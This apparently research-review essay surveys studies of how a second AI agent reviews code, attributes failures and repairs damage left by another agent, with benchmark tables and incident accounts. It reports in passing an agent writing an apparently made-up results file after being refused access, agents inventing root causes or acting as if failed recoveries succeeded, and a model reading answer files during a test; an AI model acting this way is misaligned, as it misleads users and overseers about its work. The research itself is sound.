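Reviewers do far better on bugs that people have already found. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, pointed out 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before a change went in and 64.2% of those they caught afterwards. The bugs in Cuadron and Gupta's test were all ones that an agent had missed when it tested its work and declared it finished. A repairing agent will face bugs like these more often.

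*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared how reviewers from the same company as Claude Haiku 4.5 and reviewers from another company judged programs Haiku had written. The outcome depended heavily on what counted as a catch. All the programs had passed the tests Haiku could see, but 110 had failed hidden tests, while the other 150 had passed those too. Each reviewer read every program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any reading raised an objection serious enough to block it.

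| Reviewer | Rule for a flag | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (different company) | Serious objection | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (same company, stronger than the writer) | Serious objection | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any objection | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Any objection | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Under the strict rule, the outside model looks about eight times as good. Under the looser one, Claude Sonnet flags more defective programs, but also more programs that are correct. Sonnet had raised objections to many of the defective programs without rating those objections as serious, though Dong did not check whether they described the actual defects. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports a similar result. In 163 reviews of wrong patches, the reviewer named a specific concern about how the code worked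 but passed the patch anyway. Changing the rule for when a reviewer blocks a repair might therefore help an operator as much as switching to a different reviewer.

Repeated reading also favoured the outside model, GPT-5.6 Terra, because its answers varied and each new reading could catch something else. Dong's system ran the Claude reviewers on a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so eight readings added little to one. Under the strict rule, the gap was 10 points after one reading and 26 after eight.

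The same study compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers of Claude's code. Astra is the stronger model and ran at a high reasoning setting. After four readings each, Astra had caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective programs, with almost no difference in false alarms. Because both models are from OpenAI, the improvement came from Astra's greater ability, or at least from more reasoning, and not from a change of company.

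Stronger models also seem to do less damage. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared two pairs of related models and found that the stronger model in each pair rejected fewer correct programs (3.8% against 18.6%, and 9.4% against 18.4%). In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents repaired programs that had stopped working after their environment changed. One of Codex's 58 repairs cut the program's performance in the original environment by more than half. For three open models, that happened in more than a fifth of repairs.

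However, a capable agent may still make unnecessary repairs. A coding agent in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* caught all 157 faulty programs but also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 sessions where it ran commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix and then tested only the fix. An agent that did this in a live system would change the database before finding out whether it was broken.

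There is stronger evidence for choosing a capable repairing model than for choosing one different from the model that made the mistake. Codex made Claude's work worse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing itself. The clearest benefits came when the second model was at least as good as the first, and Olausson and colleagues had already found that self-repair works best when a stronger model explains the fault. Using a different model may still help, as the theory of joint failure predicts and Song's result with a mixed pair weakly suggests, but none of these experiments compared two equally capable reviewers that differed only in origin. An operator choosing a repairing agent should probably pick the strongest model available, and prefer another company's only when the two are close in ability.

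### Rules that nobody wrote down

Stronger models and different models both miss some errors because nothing the reviewer can see shows that they are errors. Zietsman (2026) looked for such cases in three small experiments. Each used five short programs with one planted bug, and each reviewer read every program five times.

Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, every time. Zietsman then planted violations of professional conventions. In the first attempt, comments in the code stated the convention, so Claude only had to notice that the code and the comments disagreed. When the comments were neutral, Claude still caught three of the five bugs every time, apparently because the code contained other clues. It never caught the bug in a program that used a straight line to estimate interest rates between two known points, where bond traders customarily use a logarithmic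 formula. In all five reviews, Claude criticized how the data was sorted and called the calculation correct.

The third experiment used four reviewers: Claude, Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which also ran on a Claude model.

| Convention the program broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
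| Start of the trading day for natural gas | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in a ship's identity number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel program is the best case for using a different model. The official reserve times are 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, and the program had swapped them. Gemini caught the mistake in every review, while Claude wrote in every review that the swapped values were the official ones. A different model didn't help with the medical codes. The program allowed codes for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, to be the main diagnosis, which they can't be, and none of the 20 reviews noticed.

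These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose obscure bugs. Prewritten tests caught every bug, but only because their author knew where the bugs were. The conventions were also public, so a model could have learned them in training. A company's private rules are harder still, because no outside vendor's model will have seen them.

Less contrived evidence supports the same conclusion. In Dong's study, three groups of reviewers never flagged 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two models later judged that for 44 of these, the written description didn't settle what the program should have done. No human checked those judgements, and the reviewers did flag some programs with unclear descriptions. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, review agents did much worse on two large industry codebases than on public projects, partly because far more of the industry bugs required knowledge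 of the project that wasn't in the change itself.

The shop has this kind of problem. If no document states the rule that separates `ship_to` from `address`, a second model from any company has to guess it from the column names, and a strong model may confidently guess wrong. It could find the rule in old orders and delivery records if it had access to them. In Zietsman's first run with Gemini, the model found files on the computer's disk that stated the conventions and read them before answering. Zietsman had to repeat the run with the files out of reach because reading them was cheating on the test, though it would have been the right first step in a repair.

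## What must the repairing agent see to find the true cause?

A repair depends on what the repairing agent can read as well as on which model it uses. If the agent can open the file that states a rule, it doesn't have to guess the rule. Even a strong model may produce a well-argued but wrong diagnosis if it works from a bad handover summary or an out-of-date copy of the database.

### What to hand over

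Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test of how well agents take over from an agent that has failed. Letta had the small model GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that an agent does by typing commands. Where it failed, five stronger models continued from the files and settings it had left behind. The five models averaged 26.3% on the ordinary tasks and 11.2% when they inherited a failed attempt.

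Some of that drop may come from the choice of tasks. Letta kept only tasks that one model had failed, and such tasks tend to be hard for other models too. But difficulty can't explain why the models did worse when Letta gave them a summary of the earlier actions than when they had the damaged environment alone, and worst when they had the full record. Letta published this order without the scores, so the differences could be large or small.

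The models also ranked differently at recovery than on ordinary tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best of the five on ordinary tasks, with 34.8%, but came third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery even though it scored only 20.2% on ordinary tasks. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to choose a repairing agent by its scores on repair tasks when those are available.

*ContinuityBench* offers weaker support for short handovers. A program interrupted GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash partway through their tasks, and an agent resumed from the live state of the system. Average success fell from 41.7% without interruptions to 28.0% with them. The resuming agent received nothing, a structured summary, or the summary plus a full record of the earlier actions. The summary alone beat the summary with the full record in 11 of 18 settings. It would win at least that many by chance about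 a quarter of the time, so this is hardly evidence that full records do harm, but it suggests that they aren't reliably better.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied a much smaller handover, the error message a model receives when its last command fails. The agent should repeat the command after a temporary fault such as a dropped connection, correct it after a correctable fault such as an empty field, and stop and tell the user if access is refused. When the error appeared only in the tool's output, as it normally does, five of six open models repeated the command after a temporary fault at most 37% of the time. When a separate note restated the error, the same five almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable faults.

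Woo and colleagues then tested whether to keep the failed command in the record. In these tests the note also told the model what to do next, so the scores measure whether it followed advice more than whether it could diagnose the error. In short invented scenarios, keeping the failed command changed scores by only two to four percentage points if the note came in a new message. In real coding sessions, keeping it raised one model's share of correct next actions from 45.6% to 57.8%. The other model's share rose from 51.1% to 55.6%, which could easily be chance. These coding cases all came from six sessions, and leaving out a single session could make even the larger gain statistically insignificant.

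The note's position could matter much more than its content. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped after 95% of the errors it could not fix. When a program deleted the failed command and attached the note to the user's original request, the model stopped after only 2% of these errors. When the failed command stayed in place and the note was in a new message, the model stopped every time.

In a small test, Woo and colleagues asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the notes switched on, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs, and in the other 5 it wrote a results file anyway, which it must have made up. A repairing agent that can't read the shop's logs could likewise fill the `ship_to` column with made-up values.

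An agent can also work poorly because it has too little history. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change that was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete older reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

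These results are compatible if the value of a record depends on how much of it is wrong and whether the errors are marked. Recovery-Bench supplied a weak model's failed work without marking which steps were good or bad. In the coding sessions, the record was ordinary work with one clearly labelled failure. The reasoning Claude lost was presumably mostly sound.

In the shop, the repairing agent needs some history, because the live database no longer shows that a `ship_to` column existed. The list of commands would show what was dropped and when. The acting agent's remark that the column was redundant would only hinder the repair. Leaving out such conclusions seems sensible but may not be enough, since the records in Recovery-Bench consisted largely of commands and their output. An operator could also let the repairing agent inspect the system first and open the old record only to answer a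 specific question. None of these studies tested this.

### A second source of evidence

A repairing agent can avoid a misleading handover by checking the system directly, but only if what it reads is correct. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second source of evidence helps compared with a second model. In the simulation, an agent proposed a change to a system, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and the change went ahead only if two checks approved it. In each check, a small model read one copy of the system's state and judged whether the change was safe.

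Suppose an agent wants to alter a database, but a manager has just withdrawn permission. The agent read the old permission through one interface. A second interface uses the same out-of-date copy, so any model that reads it will also see the old permission. Only a source with its own connection to the live system would show the withdrawal.

The first check always used the model Qwen3-4B and an interface to the same data that the agent had read. The second check used either the same model or Phi-4-mini, and either the same data or an independent copy. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe changes that both checks approved:

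| | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Second model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source lowered the rate by 40.9 percentage points, and changing the model lowered it by 11.3. The gap was widest when both interfaces to the shared data were out of date. In that case, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe changes if they read the same data, and 7.3% if one of them read the independent copy.

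Even the modest benefit of the second model may come mostly from its tendency to reject changes, whether or not they are safe. When Phi-4-mini read the independent copy, it rejected 62.8% of the safe changes, compared with 26.5% for Qwen. Adding Phi-4-mini to a system that already had two sources reduced unsafe changes from 14.7% to 10.1% of all cases, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed safely from 45.3% to 27.5%.

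The independent copy helped only while it was more accurate than the shared data. When every source was degraded, two Qwen checks approved 80.5% of unsafe changes with an independent source and 87.4% without one. With both an independent source and a second model, the checks still approved 41.4%.

Zheng, Li and colleagues built most of their scenarios around faulty or out-of-date data, so an operator shouldn't expect a gain of 40.9 points in practice. How much a second source helps depends on how often the first one is wrong. The order of the two effects is more believable, because it also held when simple rules replaced the language models. The models were very small. A larger one might notice an old date on a copy of the database, but it still couldn't discover a withdrawn permission from data that showed the permission as valid.

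A separate test on financial documents did not reproduce the effect. The models judged answers to questions about company accounts, and some of the answers came from corrupted tables. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. The correct table didn't help because the models couldn't do the underlying task.

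Better evidence doesn't guarantee a better decision. Zheng, Li and colleagues took 192 unsafe proposals and had the agent that made each one check the system again. The agent still proposed something unsafe in 92.2% of cases after reading another interface to the same data, and in 69.8% after reading an independent copy. Evidence can also go out of date between the check and the action, as their later test with a live database showed.

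For the shop, this means two dashboards fed by the same nightly copy are one source, however many models read them. The courier's delivery records are independent because the courier wrote them down separately. A repairing agent can't always tell which sources are connected, so Zheng, Li and colleagues recommend labelling every tool result with where the data came from and when it was read.

### Finding the decisive step

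An agent with an accurate record still has to find the mistake in it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this skill called Who&When, with 184 failed jobs by teams of agents. For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the job succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

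In the shop, the decisive step is the agent mistaking `ship_to` for a duplicate, not the later command that dropped the column.

The best methods in the 2025 study named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, repeated the test with newer models:

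| Model | Right step in short records (average 9 steps) | Right step in long records (average 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

In 2025, GPT-4o's best scores were 25.5% on the short records and 8.8% on the long ones, compared with about 19% and 4% for random guessing. The newer models are much better, but even the best missed the decisive step in about three-fifths of the long records. The percentages imply only 28 long records, so small differences between models mean little. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and Opus 5 got it right for 82.1% of the long records.

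All five models did worse on the longer records. Length may not be the only reason, because the short and long records came from different kinds of agent teams. But in the 2025 study, accuracy also fell with length among the long records alone, and it was close to zero for records of 93 to 130 steps. The exact step is harder to identify when there are more steps to choose from, so Zhang, Yin and colleagues also counted answers within five steps of the right one. This raised the best score on the long records to 43.1%. A location this rough might be enough to start a repair, although the permitted range of 11 steps covers more than a third of an average long record.

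A perfect score may be impossible, because people disagree about the answers. The three experts spent about 84 hours on their labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them. *DoVer* (2025) found ambiguous cases in the same dataset. It also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24% by refining the instructions. Records of real work can contain several mistakes that each look like the cause. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) collected 486 records of customer service and software work, including cases like this. Some of the records are about 120 steps long.

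Tracing the connections between steps can help. *FALAT* (2026) traces which earlier steps each step depended on, and its best version found the decisive step in 29.1% of the long Who&When records, compared with 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best model without this method. The same approach would suit the shop, where an agent could start from the missing column, find the command that dropped it, and then check what that command relied on.

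Some models may also have information about the mistake that they fail to use. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out the decisive step from a model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the short records, while the model's own best answer was right on 14.3%. Tsui similarly found that a small prompt can get a model to make corrections it already has the knowledge to make. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may have relied on where mistakes usually occur in a record. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounder in this kind of test.

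### Diagnosing a running service

The logs of an online service are much larger than the record of one agent's work and mostly unrelated to the failure. OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, contains 335 failures and more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The best solve rate Zhao and colleagues list for it is 11.34%.

Later tests show why a correct-looking answer can still be a poor basis for a repair. In the 500 cases of OpenRCA 2.0, the share of correct answers was 76.0% when an agent only had to name the right service, 61.5% when it also had to trace a verified path from the cause to the symptom, and 20.7% when it had to find every root cause. In ORCA-bench, which has 1,079 tasks on a live system, agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases. Zhao and colleagues also report that access to the source code changed every score in that benchmark. None of these figures is specific to faults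 that an AI agent caused.

Agents seem to be better at collecting evidence than at interpreting it. Zhao and colleagues cite production comparisons in which much of an agent's advantage came from finding more evidence, and less from reasoning better about the same evidence. Telling agents where to look can also help. In Flow-of-Action, a system they reviewed, written troubleshooting procedures raised the accuracy of locating a fault from 35.5% to 64.0%.

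Alex Palcuie is an engineer at Anthropic whose job is to keep Claude running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk published in August 2026, he recalled asking Claude about a rise in server errors on New Year's Eve. He had given Claude a guide to how requests move through the system and where the company keeps its data. Claude searched the logs and found that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them, and they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created at about the same time. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have looked only at the errors and reported an ordinary bug.

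Claude did much worse with a fault in the cache that its own servers use. The cache stores intermediate results so that the servers don't have to process a whole conversation again for every new word. When it breaks, the servers must reprocess many conversations at once. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when the errors appear. Claude repeatedly mistook this for a rise in demand and recommended adding servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. New servers might have absorbed some of the load, but the cache would still have been broken.

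The graph fits both explanations, so a second model looking at it could easily make the same mistake. Measuring how often the cache was working, or counting new requests from customers, would probably have shown which explanation was right. Palcuie knew to consider the cache because he had seen the same outage many times. He could add that explanation to Claude's standing instructions, but he expected Claude to confuse cause and correlation in other situations. This is one engineer's account, and he didn't count how often Claude got the cause right.

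Palcuie found the same weakness in the incident reports that Claude drafts. Claude tends to settle on a single cause, and it doesn't know the system's history, such as why engineers never tested a backup database. His team now tells Claude to mark anything it is unsure about, and people must resolve every mark before the report becomes official. This also makes a mistaken report less likely to mislead a later agent.

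### Facts outside the code

Missing facts also help explain why the review agents in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* did worse on a company's internal code than on public projects. Detection was up to 25.5% lower on the benchmark's 800 known bugs from internal codebases than on its 1,000 from public projects. A reviewer could see the bug in the changed lines themselves in 46.1% of the public cases but only 22.8% of the internal ones.

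That difference explained only about a fifth of the drop. The public projects may also have been easier because models had been trained on some of their code, whereas the internal code was certainly new to them. The internal codebases were also far larger, averaging more than 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000. Among the public projects, however, codebase size had no clear effect on detection once the researchers accounted for the size of each change.

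On the public projects, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. Even Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer, described it correctly in 75%. Sometimes the agents trusted a false description. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a comment and the author's summary both described the intended behavior, but the code did something else. Every model approved the change.

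Agents could often have gotten better evidence by running the code, but they did this in only about 8% of their turns. When Opus 5 reviewed a change to a video downloader, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code. The code found the video's identifier on only two of the nine livestream pages Opus 5 tested, which exposed a bug that some other models had missed.

In July 2026, LiteLLM, a company whose software passes requests from applications to different AI models, had a failure that neither people nor AI reviewers caught. According to *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), it began with an attempted repair. Coding sessions with Claude were breaking off because some older models rejected instructions placed in the middle of a conversation. A customer wrote a patch that moved all of these instructions to the beginning, and the errors stopped after LiteLLM adopted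 it.

But the patch also made the service much more expensive. Claude's provider charges less for text it has already processed, as long as the new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. About every three turns, a new instruction moved to the beginning, so the messages after it no longer matched and the customer paid full price for them again. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of text billed at the lower price fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. Every reply was still correct, so no alarm went off.

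The human reviewer saw a small patch with passing tests, and the AI reviewers raised no objection about the cost. Wang and colleagues write that nobody involved had the information to connect the patch with the cache. A second model given the same patch and tests would probably have approved it as well. But some of that information was public, because Anthropic had documented the new kind of instruction, though incompletely, on 28 May, a month before LiteLLM accepted the patch. An agent that had asked why the errors started might have found that documentation.

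The tests missed the problem because each consisted of a single request, and the extra cost appeared only over several turns. After a customer sent a detailed report on 8 July, LiteLLM reproduced the fault and found the cause the same day. It released a fix two days later. It now requires engineers to reproduce a bug in the customer's application and understand its root cause before they accept a fix, and it runs weekly tests that measure cost as well as errors.

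Anthropic has tested whether access to more code would have helped its reviewers. The bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning had passed several human and automated reviews, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It involved an interaction between Claude Code and other parts of Anthropic's systems, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic later gave its review tool the faulty changes again, along with the other codebases needed to understand them. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

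The extra code was therefore not enough for the older model. Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without it, and a test on one known bug can't show how much the extra code or the newer model usually helps. Anthropic has still decided to let its review tool read additional codebases. An operator could similarly give a repairing agent read access to the systems on either side of the one that failed, which for the shop would be the warehouse software and the courier's records.

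## Does repair by an agent make losses larger or smaller?

A repairing agent can find the true cause and still do damage when it acts, as the agent at DataTalks.Club did. Whether an operator should let it act depends on how often it succeeds, how often it does harm, and how much each outcome is worth. Compared with leaving the damage alone, an attempted repair changes the expected loss like this:

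change in expected loss = −(chance of success × loss avoided) + (chance of harm × added loss) + cost of delay

If the result is negative, repair reduces losses on average.

In the shop, a successful repair restores the correct delivery addresses. The loss avoided is the money the shop would otherwise have spent on refunds and lost in future orders. This is less than the full cost of the incident, because nothing can recover what was lost in the hour before anyone noticed.

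A repair agent could do harm by restoring last night's backup over the live database, which would erase the day's orders. It could also point the warehouse software at the billing addresses. That would be worse than doing nothing, because parcels could go to the wrong places instead of staying in the warehouse.

Delay costs money because nothing leaves the warehouse while the repair agent works. An engineer who could have started at once may also wait for the agent to give up, and by then the shop may have deleted its oldest logs.

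### A hundred repairs

Suppose an agent attempts repairs in 100 incidents, each with $10,000 at stake. It repairs 70, leaves 25 unchanged and makes 5 worse, and delay costs nothing. The successful repairs save $700,000. If each harmful attempt adds $20,000 in losses, the agent still saves $600,000 overall. It breaks even if each harmful attempt adds $140,000, or fourteen times the original stake.

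But suppose that four of the harmful attempts add $20,000 each and the fifth destroys the only backup, at a cost of $1 million. The five attempts then add $1,080,000, making total losses $380,000 higher than if nobody had attempted any repairs. Protecting the backup would have saved $1 million, while raising the number of successes from 70 to 80 would have saved only $100,000.

An operator can't easily learn the chance of such a disaster from experience. With the other figures unchanged, the agent's break-even rate is one $1 million loss in about 160 incidents. At that rate, an operator who watches 100 incidents will, more often than not, see no disaster.

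The average success rate can also be misleading. Suppose that 60 of the incidents came from slips, such as a mistyped file path, and 40 from the acting agent misreading the system. A repairing agent with the same blind spots might fix nearly all the slips and few of the misreadings. It would probably also do most of its harm in the second group, where it acts on a false belief. For example:

| Cause of the incident | Incidents | Repaired | Made worse | Change in total loss |
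|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 60 | 57 | 0 | −$570,000 |
| Misreading | 40 | 13 | 5 | +$950,000 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 5 | +$380,000 |

This is the financial effect of correlated failure. The operator would do best to let the agent repair only slips, but would need a way to identify slips in advance. Asking the agent wouldn't be enough, because an agent that mistakes `ship_to` for a copy of `address` hasn't detected its misreading.

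### The human alternative

A human responder is a fairer comparison for the agent than no repair, because failures are rarely left unrepaired. If no agent repaired the shop's database, an engineer would.

Suppose that engineers would repair 80 of the 100 incidents and make two worse, adding $20,000 each time. They also start later than an agent would, which costs $500 per incident. They save $710,000 overall. An agent whose five harmful attempts add $20,000 each saves $600,000, so it is far better than nothing but worse than the engineers. If the late start costs $2,000 per incident, however, the engineers save only $560,000 and the agent is the better choice. (This leaves out wages, and the option of passing the agent's 25 unrepaired incidents to an engineer.)

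Human repairs can also go badly wrong. In July 2012 Knight Capital, an American brokerage, installed new code on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock markets, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old, defective function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the function on. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, while the eighth kept sending orders that it had already filled.

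The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the American securities regulator's order in the case, reports that the staff then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This "worsened the problem", because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, which lost it more than $460 million. The SEC doesn't say how much the rollback added to the loss.

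Removing the newest code is a sensible first guess after a bad release. It failed here because the rollback changed only the servers, while customers' orders still carried a signal that had a different meaning in the old code. Staff could have stopped the losses without diagnosing the fault by disconnecting the system from the market, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do that.

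The case also contains one of the better arguments for using agents. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff did not act on them, but an agent that read every message might have.

Agents are hard to compare with people partly because harmful human repairs can also be missing from the record. The SEC's (2013) press release on the case describes the faulty installation and the ignored emails but omits the rollback.

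### How well agents recover

Benchmarks give some idea of how often recovery succeeds and what kinds of harm it causes, but they can't supply the dollar amounts in the formula.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or migrating a database, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, the server carried out the agent's command but the confirmation never arrived. An agent that simply repeats the command may then charge a customer twice. A run counted as recovered only if every required effect had happened exactly once.

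Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but on the tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. With a simple retry, 53.3% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 80% of the normal runs but recovered only about 21% of the time with a simple retry.

These figures probably reflect the tools more than the models. The simple retry was a fixed rule that repeated a failed command up to three times. With it, the small models' recovery rate on most tasks was either 0% or 100%, depending on how the service handled a repeated command. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognize and ignore repeated commands, the newer models recovered 97.2% of the time and produced no duplicates. The 21 failures all left required work undone. In 17 of them, the model's provider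 returned an error before the agent acted.

Timing mattered too. On four of the tasks, the newer models' recovery rates depended heavily on when the fault happened:

| When the fault happened | Retry at once | Check the system, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 75.0% |

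The middle row is the most relevant to repair, because a repairing agent often inherits a half-finished change. All the successes in that row came from one cloud task in which the agent could see how far the change had got. In a task using Git, a program that tracks versions of code, a leftover lock file blocked every further command, and the recovery method could not remove it. Four tasks are too few for a general rate, but they show that an agent needs a safe way to finish or reverse a change as well as a way to inspect it.

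The shop could run into the same problem if the agent loses its connection halfway through a list of replacements to send for lost parcels. Some customers will get two replacements if the agent starts again from the top, and others will get none if it assumes that the whole list went through.

Another way to recover is to return to the state before the mistake and continue from there. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models that operate a computer through its mouse and keyboard could do this. They took tasks that a model had completed and had the same model deliberately go wrong partway through, then try to get back. Recovery counted only if the screen matched the earlier one and the rest of the original steps worked when a program replayed them. The second condition catches hidden damage, such as an altered settings file.

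The models rarely restored the earlier state unless told to. Without instructions, EvoCUA-32B, the strongest of the open models, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to do so raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average across the models. The unprompted figures probably understate how well these models can repair mistakes, because a model could fix an error without returning to the earlier screen, for example by changing a wrong font to the right one.

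Bang and colleagues also measured whether attempts to go back helped models finish whole tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

The two models that were worst at returning to an earlier state completed fewer tasks when they tried it. With only two runs per model, any of these differences could be chance, but the pattern makes sense because a failed attempt leaves the system in a state that is neither the damaged one nor the original. Some models then carried on as if they had succeeded. In one case, a terminal window covered the font menu, and the model tried to scroll through the menu as if it were still open. Google's agent made a similar mistake when it looked for files in a folder it had never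 created.

EvoCUA can do worse when it attempts a rollback itself, but it benefited when a program returned it to an earlier state. Bang and colleagues replayed its failed tasks up to a point before the error and let it continue from there. When it had only a few tries, it solved more of the tasks this way than by starting over.

The record handed over also affected the completion rate. Qwen3.5-9B completed 44.3% of tasks when its recovery instructions came with the record up to the last good state, and 40.5% when the record also included the mistake. This fits Letta's finding that a full record of failed work can hinder the next agent.

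Some harm can't be reversed by undoing the action that caused it. If an agent posts employees' personal data in a public channel, deleting the message doesn't help with the people who have already read it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks that begin after an agent has done something harmful, such as exposing data, losing files or running a malicious program. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to put things right, and human judges choose the better recovery from each pair.

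Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when the software around it first generated ten plans and a small model trained on human preferences picked one. Li and colleagues estimate from the judges' choices that people would prefer this version to Sonnet's unaided attempt 67% of the time. Both recoveries in a pair may have failed, though, so this figure doesn't measure how often repair succeeds. The benchmark also starts after the harm has been detected, and detection took an hour in the shop.

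People may not prefer the recovery plans that best limit losses. In 1,130 comparisons of written plans, raters tended to favor fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. In the shop, restoring only the column would be such a plan, but the next migration would drop the column again. The raters also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so there may be no single standard of a good recovery for an agent to learn.

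### Repeated attempts

An agent whose first repair fails can try again, but each new attempt could also do harm. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) measured this on Terraform code, which describes cloud infrastructure and was also involved in the DataTalks.Club case. In each of the 5,968 runs analyzed, one of two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large, wrote the code and then revised it up to five times. After each version, a checking program listed security faults, such as unencrypted storage, for the model to fix.

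The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% for the first version to 83.4% after four repairs, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. The fall may mean little, because runs left the sample once they passed every check, so the later averages cover the harder runs.

The individual checks give better evidence of harm. In 24.8% of the repair rounds, at least one check that had passed before the repair failed afterwards. But many checks apply to several parts of a system, and one part may have been failing all along. Counting only checks that passed everywhere before the repair and failed everywhere after it lowers the figure to 5.2%.

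Agyekum and Santos consider the strict count more defensible and put most of the difference down to the way the checks work. But as they acknowledge, it also misses real damage. If a repair removes the encryption from one of two storage areas, the strict count ignores it, even though anyone who gets into that area can now read the data. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two. (Their headline rates of 13.8% and 3.3% are lower because they cover all the runs, including at least 1,500 with no repair round to compare.)

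Large edits were riskier. Rounds that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. In most of the rounds that broke a check, the model added, removed or reorganized whole blocks of code. Later rounds restored 36.6% of the broken checks. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three repairs, by which point the models had made nearly all their improvement.

Earlier studies of this kind of repair reported only the score of the best version so far, which can never fall. That makes sense for code, where a programmer can discard a worse version, but not for a live database with no saved copy.

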